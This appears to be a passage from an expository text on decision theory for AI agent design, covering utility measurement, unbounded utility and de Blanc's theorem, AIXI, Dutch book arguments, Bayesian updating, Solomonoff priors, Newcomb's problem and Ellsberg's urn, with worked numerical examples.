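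Because utilities can be rescaled, the standard gamble also cannot show whether an outcome is better for one person than for another. Two patients may both give full health a 1 even if it is better for one of them. An agent that has to weigh one person's interests against another's needs some further basis for the comparison.

### Caution about money

Most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $50 or $150, although the gamble also averages $100. Buchak notes that this does not seem irrational. Expected-utility theory explains the preference by the shape of the utility function.

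Suppose these amounts are all the money a person will have and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli proposed. The gamble's expected utility is (ln 50 + ln 150) / 2 = (3.91 + 5.01) / 2 = 4.46, less than the ln 100 = 4.61 she gets from a certain $100. The gamble is as good to her as a certain $86.60, so she would give up as much as $13.40 of its $100 average to avoid the risk. She would do so because the graph of her utility function bends downwards. Going from $100 to $150 adds 0.41 to her utility, less than the 0.69 she loses by going from $100 to $50.

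The standard gamble would give the same curve. With $50 at 0 and $150 at 1, her utility for $100 is 0.63, so she needs at least a 63 per cent chance of $150, with $50 otherwise, before she will give up a certain $100. Someone with a straight-line utility function would accept an even chance, while someone whose curve bends upwards would accept a lower one and would pay to gamble.

Her caution depends on the size of the stakes compared with her wealth. If she already has $10,000, the same gamble is as good to her as a certain $99.88, and she would give up only 12 cents to avoid it.

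An expected-utility maximiser has no separate parameter for caution, so a designer who wants an investment program to avoid large risks has to make its utility function concave in wealth. She should not also subtract a risk penalty from the expected utility, because the concavity already accounts for the risk.

### Why measured utilities disagree

Another common way to measure the patient's utility, the *time trade-off*, involves no risk. An interviewer asks him how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years with the pain. If he says 14, the utility of living with the pain is 14/20 = 0.7, as before. The two methods should give the same number for someone who maximises expected utility and values every year of life equally.

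Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, used both methods to value three states of imperfect health. The methods gave significantly different values for the same states. The researchers also measured whether people weighed losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion), gave stated probabilities more or less weight than they should (probability weighting), and valued later years of life as much as earlier ones. After they corrected for all three, the differences between the methods disappeared for every state.

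Suppose, for example, that the true utility of living with the pain is 0.7, but the patient gives each year of life 5 per cent less weight than the year before. The years he gives up in the time trade-off come at the end of his life, so losing them matters little to him. He would accept about 11.6 healthy years in place of 20 with the pain, and the method would give a utility of 0.58. The standard gamble would still give 0.7, since both non-fatal outcomes last 20 years.

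Loss aversion distorts the standard gamble. Suppose the patient takes his present condition as his baseline and counts losses double. A cure is a gain of 0.3 and death is a loss of 0.7, so he is indifferent when *p* × 0.3 = 2 × (1 − *p*) × 0.7, which gives *p* = 0.82. If the designer describes both options as ways of escaping certain death, he may take death as his baseline instead. His present condition and a cure are then both gains, and he answers 0.7. The framing changes his answer by 0.12 although the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

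Errors of this size can change what the program recommends. It recommends the operation only if living with the pain has a utility below about 0.714, so it would favour the operation at 0.58 or 0.7 but advise against it at 0.82. A designer who cannot settle on one figure can at least check whether the recommendation is the same across the plausible range.

The corrections depend on a theory of which parts of an answer are mistakes. Lipman and colleagues used prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. If the patient cares more about keeping what he has than about gaining more, 0.82 may describe his preferences better than the corrected 0.7. The study also covered only three states. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) extended this kind of correction from students to 150 members of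 the public, who valued six health states using a version of the time trade-off that can handle states worse than death.

Estimates of what a year of healthy life is worth to people in money also vary with the procedure used. Attema, Krol and colleagues (2017) compared three procedures in *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* and got considerably different results. Their averages were plausible only after they trimmed the lowest and highest 5 per cent of the values.

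### When utility has no upper limit

The patient's scale covered only three histories, each with a finite utility. New problems appear when an agent considers infinitely many histories and there is no highest possible utility.

Nicolas Bernoulli's coin game, now known as the St Petersburg game, has an infinite expected payoff in money but only a modest value under logarithmic utility. In the version in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), the prize is $2 if the game ends on the first toss and doubles with each further toss. If we ignore the player's other wealth, the expected utility is 2 × ln 2, or ln 4, so the game is as good as a certain $4.

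However, larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose a player whose first head comes on toss *n* receives e^(2ⁿ) dollars. The first four prizes are about $7, $55, $2,981 and $8.9 million. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected utility is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, an endless sum of 1s. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) concludes that logarithmic utility is in this sense not qualitatively different from linear utility. The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit, since for every *n* some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ.

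According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the modern form of the puzzle states the prizes directly in units of utility. Every prize is finite, but the game's expected utility is infinite, so the rule values the game above any prize it can pay. By this rule, a player who has just won 1,024 units should hand them back for another turn, although she has only about one chance in a thousand of winning more than that. The rule also fails to rank one version of the game above another that always pays one unit less, because both have infinite expected utility.

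Richard Jeffrey replied that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because nobody has an unlimited bank. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that the expected utility is still infinite if the agent gives any probability above zero to the offer being genuine.

In a variant called the Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* units if the first head comes on an odd-numbered toss *n* and loses that amount if it comes on an even-numbered one. The expected utility is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ and so on. The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order, but rearranging them can give any other total, and the formula for expected utility doesn't specify an order. Hájek and Smithson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, imagine someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If she gives even a tiny probability to ending up in the Pasadena game, neither dinner has a definite expected utility.

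A single prize can also cause trouble if utility has no upper limit. On the scale where 20 healthy years have a utility of 1 and immediate death has 0, some history would have a utility of 2 billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of that history, with death otherwise, has an expected utility of 2, so the program would advise a healthy patient to accept almost certain death. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* attributes this argument to Robert Aumann, who used it to defend an upper limit on utility.

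A different response is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed disregarding anything with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 disregards his roughly equal chance of dying within a day. But this rule would disregard every possible order of a shuffled pack of cards, since each has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, even though one of them is certain to occur. Nicholas Smith has defended a version in which the threshold varies between decisions. An objection in the encyclopedia entry is that he shows only that an agent may ignore small probabilities, while avoiding the paradox requires showing that it must.

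### De Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc (2009) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* that some agents face the problem even if nobody ever offers them such a game, because their own hypotheses about the world are enough to cause it.

His agent takes actions and receives observations in turn, without end. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could produce, and a program can calculate a lower limit for each of these probabilities. A universal prior, which favours environments with short programs, meets this condition.
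- Utility depends only on the complete sequence of observations.
- Utility is "computably unbounded" from above. This means that for any number *m*, some finite run of observations guarantees a utility above *m* whatever comes later, and a program can verify such guarantees.

An undiscounted sum of non-negative rewards can satisfy the third assumption, since a million rewards of 1 guarantee a total of at least a million. De Blanc proved that, under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or plus infinity. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose in either case.

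The proof uses the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. Let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on some list produces before stopping. No program can calculate a function that eventually stays above B(*n*). For each *n*, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has observed so far and then delivers observations worth at least B(*n*), whatever the agent does.

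The probability of each such environment has a computable lower bound, so one divided by the probability is less than some computable function of *n*. B(*n*) exceeds that function for infinitely many *n*, and each time it does, the environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The sum therefore has infinitely many terms that are at least 1 and cannot converge to a finite value. More evidence doesn't help the agent, because the construction can be repeated from whatever it has observed.

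De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this result. The designer could let utility depend on something other than observations. De Blanc calls his own assumption that it depends only on observations philosophically questionable, since it resembles caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Without that assumption, the theorem would no longer apply to the agent, but its expected utilities could still be infinite. The designer could also exclude some computable environments or use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be to bound the utility function.

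### What limits on utility cost

Expected utility is a weighted average, so if every utility lies between 0 and 1, every expected utility does too. Bounding utility in this way avoids the problems raised by the St Petersburg and Pasadena games and by de Blanc's theorem. Buchak notes that Savage's treatment of actions with infinitely many possible outcomes also requires a bounded utility function.

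The drawback is that the agent cares very little about large differences near the limit. Suppose an agent cures people of a disease, and its utility for curing *n* million is *n* / (*n* + 1). Curing one million is worth 0.5, curing 99 million is worth 0.99, and curing 8 billion is worth 0.999875. Given a choice between curing 99 million for certain and a 99 per cent chance of curing 8 billion, the agent prefers the 99 million. Many people would think this far too cautious when lives are at stake.

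The designer can postpone the problem by making the curve flatter, for example with *n* / (*n* + 1,000). The agent then prefers the gamble, but small chances also influence it more. Under the original function, nothing could be more than twice as good as curing one million people, so the agent would never give up that cure for less than an even chance of something better. Under the flatter function, a chance of a little over one in a thousand can be enough. A limit on utility guarantees that the sums exist, but the designer still has to decide how small a chance of a huge benefit should be able to outweigh an ordinary benefit that is certain.

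Some writers deny that utility needs a limit. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* calls the requirement "methodologically inapt", because if wealth has a limit, the utility of wealth does too. This argument works for a casino with a known amount of money, but not for de Blanc's agent, which, for any limit, gives some probability to environments that exceed it. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) disputes the mathematician Karl Menger's 1934 argument that only bounded utility functions avoid an infinite gain whatever the price of a ticket. The price matters because logarithmic utility has no lower limit either, so a ticket that could leave the buyer with nothing threatens an infinite loss. But if the prizes grew fast enough, an agent offered either a free ticket or a sure sum of money would still prefer the ticket, however large the sum.

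### Endless histories

Bounded utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which the agent can act or wait at every step. Its only reward is 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the step at which it first acts. The reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Waiting one more step before acting always increases the reward, but an agent that always waits gets 0, the same as for acting at step 1. So no policy is best, even though every history has a utility between 0 and 1.

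Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*. For any endless history, the utilities of the histories that share its first *n* steps must all approach its own utility as *n* grows. This means that events far enough in the future can make only an arbitrarily small difference to utility. The example breaks this condition at the history in which the agent waits for ever. That history has a utility of 0, but others that match it for the first million steps have utilities of nearly 1.

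Discounting can restore continuity. If the designer multiplies the reward for acting at step *t* by 0.9ᵗ, acting at steps 3, 4 and 5 is worth about 0.486, 0.492 and 0.472, and step 4 is the best time to act. She could also restore continuity by giving the history in which the agent waits forever a utility of 1. The best policy would then be never to act, so continuity guarantees that a best policy exists but not that it is sensible.

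Their generalised version of AIXI takes any continuous, non-negative utility function over finite and infinite interaction histories and follows the policy with the highest expected utility under a universal prior. They argue that such a policy always exists, for much the same reason that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point. Since the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, continuity also puts an upper limit on its utility, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply.

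Continuity rules out some goals that cause no difficulty. The button-pushing agent from the LessWrong post scores 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does. Its utility function is discontinuous for the same reason as that of the agent that waits, but it has an obvious best policy: push the button now.

### Histories that end early

The generalised agent needs utilities for finite histories because no program can identify and remove all the hypotheses in its prior that stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter show what is at stake with an environment they call "perilous". Action 1 is safe and pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. Always taking the safe action is worth

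½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + … = 1

An agent that always takes the risky action has only a 1/2ᵗ chance of still receiving rewards at step *t*, so its policy is worth

2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy has the higher value. But this calculation adds up only the rewards the agent receives, so it counts every step after the end as 0. If the designer instead gives each missing step a value of *c*, with the same weights as before, the risky policy is worth 2/3 + (2/3) × *c*, and it is the better policy if *c* exceeds ½.

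Wyeth and Hutter discuss a natural rule that does this. They suggest that when a hypothesis stops making predictions, the agent could treat what follows as unknown instead of as death. A pessimistic agent would then score the history by its worst possible continuation. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so *c* is 1 and the risky policy is worth 4/3. Pessimism makes the agent choose the more dangerous policy because the worst continuation in this environment is better than death. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would be worth 0 and the two rules would agree.

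Adding a constant to every reward can also reverse the choice, as it did for the heating agent that could shut itself down. If the designer subtracts 1 from both rewards, the reward is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the risky policy 1/3. The rule that adding a constant to utility changes nothing applies only when every history gets the same constant. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the utility of a long history more than that of a short one.

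Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this result for an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some alternative has a positive value. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available, because a history that ends has an implicit reward of 0 from then on, while every alternative has a negative value.

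Wyeth doubts that death is the right interpretation. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on an early version of the paper without complete proofs, he writes that nobody has sufficiently justified it. He and Hutter also accept that treating the missing predictions as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

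## Forming and revising the probabilities

The patient with back pain knew that the treatment would cure him with probability *p* because the questionnaire's designer told him. Outside a questionnaire, nobody tells an agent how likely rain is or how reliable its thermometer is, so it has to assign these probabilities itself and revise them as it learns.

### Measuring belief by bets

Ramsey considered other ways of measuring belief before he settled on bets. Donald Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory* that Ramsey imagined an instrument that would measure the strength of a belief as a lie detector measures nervousness, but no such instrument exists. Ramsey also considered the feeling of conviction, and rejected it because people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted. Gillies, for example, is sure that the bread he is slicing will not poison him, but feels nothing about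 it. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly how far someone is prepared to act on it, which a bet can express in numbers.

In the version that Gillies takes from de Finetti, a psychologist asks a man to name a price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains tomorrow. She decides only afterwards whether to sell him tickets at that price or buy them from him, and how many. If he knew she was selling, he would name a low price, and if he knew she was buying, a high one. Because he doesn't know which she will do, he has a reason to name the price at which he would be equally willing to buy or sell. If that price is 60p, his credence in rain is 0.6.

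The stakes have to be small, or the price will reflect his caution about money as well as his belief. The woman with $10,000 and logarithmic utility would give up only 12 cents to avoid a gamble of $50 either way, so her caution would hardly affect a bet of a dollar. Ramsey worried that people would not think hard about very small sums, so he wanted the stakes to be in units of utility. Gillies prefers money because he doubts that anyone can measure utility satisfactorily, while a £1 bet on the weather is something anyone can make.

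Another method avoids the difficulty by letting the man choose between two offers of the same prize. He wins the first if it rains and the second if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The psychologist varies the share of red balls until the man has no preference between the offers. If that happens when 60 in 100 balls are red, his credence in rain is 0.6. His attitude to risk makes no difference, because both offers carry the same prize. The prize must be worth as much to him in wet weather as in dry, so an umbrella would be unsuitable because he would value it more in the rain.

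### A sure loss

Nothing so far prevents an agent from having a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. Such an agent pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent spends 1.20, receives 1, and loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

If both credences are 0.4, a bookmaker can buy the tickets from the agent instead. The agent collects 0.80 and must pay out 1, so it again loses 0.20. It avoids a guaranteed loss only if its prices sum to 1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and, as Hájek explains, they call credences that expose an agent to one "incoherent". Even small errors allow a Dutch book. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent whose two credences are 0.51 each loses two cents on one-dollar tickets.

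Ramsey and de Finetti independently arrived at the general result. An agent's betting prices are coherent exactly when they obey the laws of probability:

- Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and a certain event has probability 1.
- If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities sum to 1.
- P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B).

The rain example shows how breaking the second law leads to a loss. Obeying the laws is enough to protect the agent from a guaranteed loss. If the prices obey them, the bookmaker's average gain from any combination of bets, calculated with the agent's own probabilities, is zero. Gains that were positive in every possible case could not average zero, so in at least one case the bookmaker makes no profit.

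### What the sure loss proves

An agent that refuses every bet cannot lose one, however odd its beliefs. Ramsey replied that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Someone who walks to the station is betting that the train will run, and would stay at home if she doubted it enough. His reply shows that acting on a belief can leave a person worse off, but not that anyone will ever assemble the particular set of bets that guarantees a loss.

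Many defenders of the Dutch book argument therefore treat the bookmaker as an illustration of the agent's fault, which is valuing the same thing in two ways. A pair of tickets, one paying 1 if it rains and the other paying 1 if it doesn't, is worth exactly 1, but the agent values the tickets at a total of 1.20 when it considers them one at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramsey mentioned the sure loss only in passing, and scholars still dispute what he meant it to show and whether any version of the argument works.

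The step from single tickets to the pair is open to question. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that an agent who cares about the net result of all its trades may have no reason to make every one of them. After paying 0.60 for the first ticket, the agent can see that buying the second would guarantee a loss, and decline it. The argument depends on the assumption that the value of several bets is the sum of their separate values. This is true when the stakes are small and the agent already maximises expected utility, but the argument was supposed to persuade people who have not yet accepted that theory.

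A bet can also affect the outcome it is about. Schwarz's point implies that I may be very confident that I will make no bets today, yet be foolish to bet on it, so the price is a bad measure of my belief. Gillies adds that bets cannot measure belief in a universal scientific law, because nobody could ever collect on a bet that a law holds everywhere and always.

The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would also sell both tickets for a total of 1.20 and pay out only 1, which guarantees it a gain of 0.20. This raises the question of why the sure loss should matter more than the sure gain. A common reply is that a coherent agent would also take the gain if someone offered it, since it accepts bets at better than its fair price, but only the incoherent agent would accept the loss.

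*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects Dutch book arguments, along with their counterpart for preferences, the money pump. The physicist Richard Cox proposed a way to derive the laws of probability without bets. He assumed, among other things, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and that of A given B. Later writers had to add assumptions to make his proof work.

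This dispute matters less to a designer than it may seem, because expected utility is a weighted average, and the weights must sum to 1 whether or not anyone offers the agent bets.

### Two doors

A prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the left door. The agent then sees a signal that points to the correct door 90 per cent of the time, wherever the prize is. Before the signal arrives, the agent can assign a probability to each of the four combinations of prize location and signal.

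| | Signal points left | Signal points right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize on the left | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Prize on the right | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 |

If the signal points left, only the first column is still possible. The agent scales up the probabilities in that column so that they sum to 1, keeping their proportions, and the left door now has probability 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93. If the signal points right, the right door has probability 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. The agent is less confident in this case because it initially considered the left door more likely.

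In general, for a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

This is Bayes' rule. P(H) is the prior, and P(H | E) becomes the agent's new probability, the *posterior*, once it has seen E.

The rule is easier to use with odds. The prior odds on the left door are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. A signal pointing left is nine times as likely if the prize is on the left as if it is on the right, so it multiplies the odds by 9, giving 13.5 to 1. A second, independent signal pointing left would raise them to 121.5 to 1, a probability of over 0.99. If the second signal only repeated the first, the odds should stay at 13.5 to 1, and an agent that treated it as independent evidence would be overconfident, with odds nine times too high.

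Even after a reliable signal, a hypothesis can remain improbable if its prior was low. If the prior for the left door were 0.01, a signal pointing left would raise the probability only to about 0.08, because most such signals would be mistakes. If the prior were exactly 0, no number of signals could raise it. Designers therefore avoid giving a probability of 0 to anything that could conceivably happen.

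The agent also cannot expect the signal to raise or lower its credence on average. Its credence in the left door has a 0.58 chance of ending at 0.93 and a 0.42 chance of ending at 0.14, which averages to its starting value of 0.6. If it could foresee that its credence would rise on average, its present credence would be too low.

### Why update this way?

The figure of 0.54 in the table comes from the multiplication law, and the agent must use it to be coherent. If the agent kept its other numbers but put the probability of "prize left and signal left" at 0.60, a bookmaker could arrange three bets that together guarantee the agent a loss. One of these bets is void, with the money returned, if the prize is on the right.

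| The agent's bet | Prize left, signal left | Prize left, signal right | Prize right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on "prize left and signal left" for 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Sells a ticket on "signal left" for 0.90, void if the prize is on the right | −0.10 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Sells nine tenths of a ticket on "prize left" for 0.54 | −0.36 | −0.36 | +0.54 |
| Total | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

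All of these bets are made before the signal, so they determine what P(left | signal left) must be now, but not what the agent must believe after the signal arrives. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with noticing this gap in 1967. An agent's beliefs could be coherent on both Monday and Tuesday, however it changed them in between.

David Lewis filled the gap with bets made at different times. Suppose the agent plans to move its probability for the left door only to 0.80 when the signal points left. Beforehand, it pays 0.931 for a ticket on the left door, to be refunded if the signal points right. It also stakes 0.076 on the signal pointing left, at odds it considers fair. If the signal points right, it loses the 0.076. If the signal points left, it wins 0.055 on the side bet but now values its ticket at 0.80 and sells it back to the bookmaker at a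 loss of 0.131, so it again loses 0.076 overall. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott 2008) gives a similar example in which three wagers cost the agent two cents however things turn out.

Strictly, this supports a rule about plans. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) concludes that an agent ought to *plan* to update by conditioning on its evidence. The bookmaker has to know the plan in advance, so he cannot exploit an agent that changes its mind without having planned to. The theorems also rely on substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire, as J. Dmitri Gallow argued in a 2019 article listed on PhilArchive. The two-door agent is an easy case because it knows it will see exactly one of two signals and will recognise which.

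### Where priors come from

Bayes' rule gives the agent its new probabilities from its old ones. Neither the rule nor coherence explains why the left door started at 0.6, since a prior of 0.1 would have been just as coherent. Gillies describes this as the main difference between the subjective theory and the older logical theory of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought that a body of evidence supports a hypothesis to one particular degree, which people can sometimes perceive. Ramsey replied that he couldn't perceive this degree of support, and suspected that others couldn't either, since they agreed so little about it.

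Most theorists think that an agent who knows the objective chances should adopt them as credences. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair should have credence 0.5 in heads. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* includes an argument for this norm.

Symmetry is the oldest source of priors where chances are unknown. If the agent has no reason to favour one door over the other, it gives each 0.5. But the answer depends on how the agent describes the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the chance of a side under 1 cm is 1/2. If every volume up to 8 cubic centimetres is equally likely, the chance is 1/8, because a side under 1 cm means a volume under 1 cubic centimetre. This was a paradox for Keynes, whose theory required one correct answer. Gillies says that on the subjective theory, symmetry is at most a heuristic.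 It may suggest two priors, and two people may each adopt a different one without either making a mistake.

Data can replace much of this guesswork. The two-door agent's figure of 90 per cent might come from 98 trials in which the signal was right 89 times. If the agent began by treating every possible accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives (89 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 0.9 for the next trial. After just one trial in which the signal was right, the same formula gives 2/3. The starting assumption matters a great deal after one trial but hardly at all after a hundred, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

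**Expert judgement** supplies probabilities when there are few records. De Finetti used to ask his students to name betting prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else in the room. A designer who takes priors from experts has to identify who knows the subject best, which is easier if she has recorded how accurate their past forecasts were.

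### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

None of these methods suits an agent that might find itself in any environment. It would need a prior over every possible sequence of observations. It cannot give equal probability to infinitely many hypotheses, because the total must be 1. If each had the same probability above 0, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability 0, the total would be 0. (De Finetti preferred to give up the rule that infinitely many probabilities add up in this way, which he thought mathematicians had adopted for convenience.) So the agent has to favour some hypotheses over others.

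Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants in the 1956 workshop usually taken as the beginning of AI research, proposed favouring the simple ones. In his scheme each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence of observations. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. The prior weight of a sequence *x* is the sum over all programs whose output begins with *x*:

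M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Suppose the agent has seen 01010101. It rules out every program whose output doesn't start with those digits. The short program "print 01 for ever" remains, and so do longer ones such as "print 01 four times, then only 0s". The short program has most of the weight, so the agent expects the next digits to be 0 and then 1.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, credits Epicurus with the idea of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and William of Ockham with the preference for simple ones. His AIXI agent adds actions, so each program stands for an environment that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. At every step, AIXI considers all the programs that fit its interaction history, gives shorter ones more weight, and picks the action with the greatest expected total future reward, assuming it will keep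 choosing the same way. This is expected-utility maximisation with rewards as the utility and Solomonoff's weights as the prior.

The prior is attractive because it rules out no computable environment and limits how much worse the agent predicts when it doesn't know the true one. If the true environment has a program of 100 bits, its weight is at least 2^−100, so the agent's total surprise at its observations is at most 100 bits more than that of someone who knew the truth. Hutter reports that a scaled-down approximation learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker from experience, without being given the rules.

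No computer can run AIXI itself, because finding M(x) requires determining which programs eventually print *x*. A machine can run all programs in parallel and add 2^−ℓ whenever one of length ℓ prints *x*, which gives a total that rises towards M(x). But some programs run for ever without printing *x*, and no general method can distinguish all of these from programs that will eventually print it. The machine can therefore never determine how far its total is below M(x).

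Critics also object that "short" depends on the programming language. Defenders usually reply that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for a hypothesis by at most the length of the translator. But a 1,000-bit translator allows the weights to differ by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. Enough observations will overcome this difference if the agent is only predicting. With little data, an agent could believe almost anything, depending on the language, and someone could design a language that made his favourite hypothesis the shortest.

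The problem is worse for an agent that acts, because its prior can stop it from collecting the evidence it needs. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitably perverse choice of language makes AIXI stick to almost any computable way of behaving, provided that this behaviour doesn't earn too little. For example, an agent's present habit might earn 0.5 per step, while its prior gives 0.9 to the hypothesis that any change of habit brings zero reward for ever. If rewards can't exceed 1 per step, the agent expects at most 0.1 per step from changing, so it never changes and never finds out that the hypothesis is false. It seems right that nobody would choose such a language, but the reason for not choosing it has to come from outside the theory. I therefore doubt that calling a prior "universal" is a reason to trust it without knowing which language it uses.

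### Given the act, or because of it

Priors and updating determine what the agent believes before it acts. The formula also needs P(h | a), the probability of a history given an action, and evidential and causal decision theorists interpret this probability differently. The two interpretations lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A predictor offers the agent an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. If she predicted that it would take only the closed box, she has already put $1 million inside. If she predicted that it would take both, she left the closed box empty. Whichever choice the agent makes, the probability that she foresaw it is 99 per cent. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, the evidential reading gives

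EU(closed box only) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

So the evidential agent takes only the closed box, and it would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate.

A causal decision theorist objects that the money is already in the box or it isn't. Let *x* be the agent's probability that the million is there. Its choice cannot affect *x*, so the sums are

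EU(closed box only) = x × 1,000,000

EU(both boxes) = x × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Whatever *x* is, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. A friend who could see into the closed box would always advise the agent to take both. Evidential theorists answer that agents who follow this advice usually leave with $1,000, while those who ignore it usually leave with $1 million. Causal theorists reply that the predictor has rewarded a disposition to choose badly, and that nobody who faces the boxes can get the larger prize by choosing differently.

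The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection to the evidential reading, from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. That reading defines P(h | a) as P(a and h) / P(a), which requires the agent to have a probability for its own action. Spohn and Levi think an agent should not assign one while it is still deciding. Causal theories don't require a probability for the action, only the probabilities of the states of the world and what each action would lead to in each state.

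Designers often face a more ordinary version of the difficulty in Newcomb's problem. A heating agent might learn from the records of a caretaker who turned the heater on only during frosts. The room was colder on days when the heater was on, so an agent that took P(cold | heater on) straight from the records would leave the heater off when trying to keep the room warm. An agent with a causal model avoids this mistake by estimating the effect of turning the heater on. A careful evidential agent also avoids it if it has already observed whether there is a frost, because among frosty days the heater is not associated with a colder room.

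### Ellsberg's urn

Both camps assume that the agent has a single probability for each thing it is uncertain about. Daniel Ellsberg challenged this in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
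| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. To fit the first, red must be more likely than black. To fit the second, "black or yellow" must be more likely than "red or yellow", and since yellow is in both, black must be more likely than red. A different utility function doesn't help, because every bet has the same two outcomes.

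One response is to give the agent a set of probabilities instead of a single number. Its credence in black could be the whole range from 0 to 2/3. It then needs a new rule for choosing. One cautious rule, for which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989, ranks each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. The lowest expected winnings are $33 for A, $0 for B, $33 for C and $67 for D, so this agent makes the popular choices. It would also quote different prices for buying and selling a ticket on black. Gillies notes that stock market dealers do this too, although the betting method for measuring belief requires a single price.

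Bayesians reply that the popular choices are a mistake. Nothing in the description favours black over yellow, so each should have probability 1/3, and the agent should be indifferent between A and B and between C and D. If the agent can choose which colour to bet on, it can toss a coin between black and yellow and win with probability exactly 1/3 whatever the urn contains. People who still dislike B may suspect that the experimenter has rigged the urn against them, or fear looking foolish. A Bayesian can represent either worry in the probabilities or the utilities.

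The reply is strong for the urn, which has an obvious symmetry, but weaker for a question such as whether a new technology will cause a war, where nobody can say why 0.03 is better than 0.05. De Finetti agreed that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he thought them useful because we can get from approximate premises to approximate conclusions mathematically only through exact calculations. In practice, a designer can run the calculation with several priors. If the prior for the left door could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, a signal pointing left narrows the range to between 0.90 and 0.95, and many decisions will be the same anywhere in that range.

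### Keeping score

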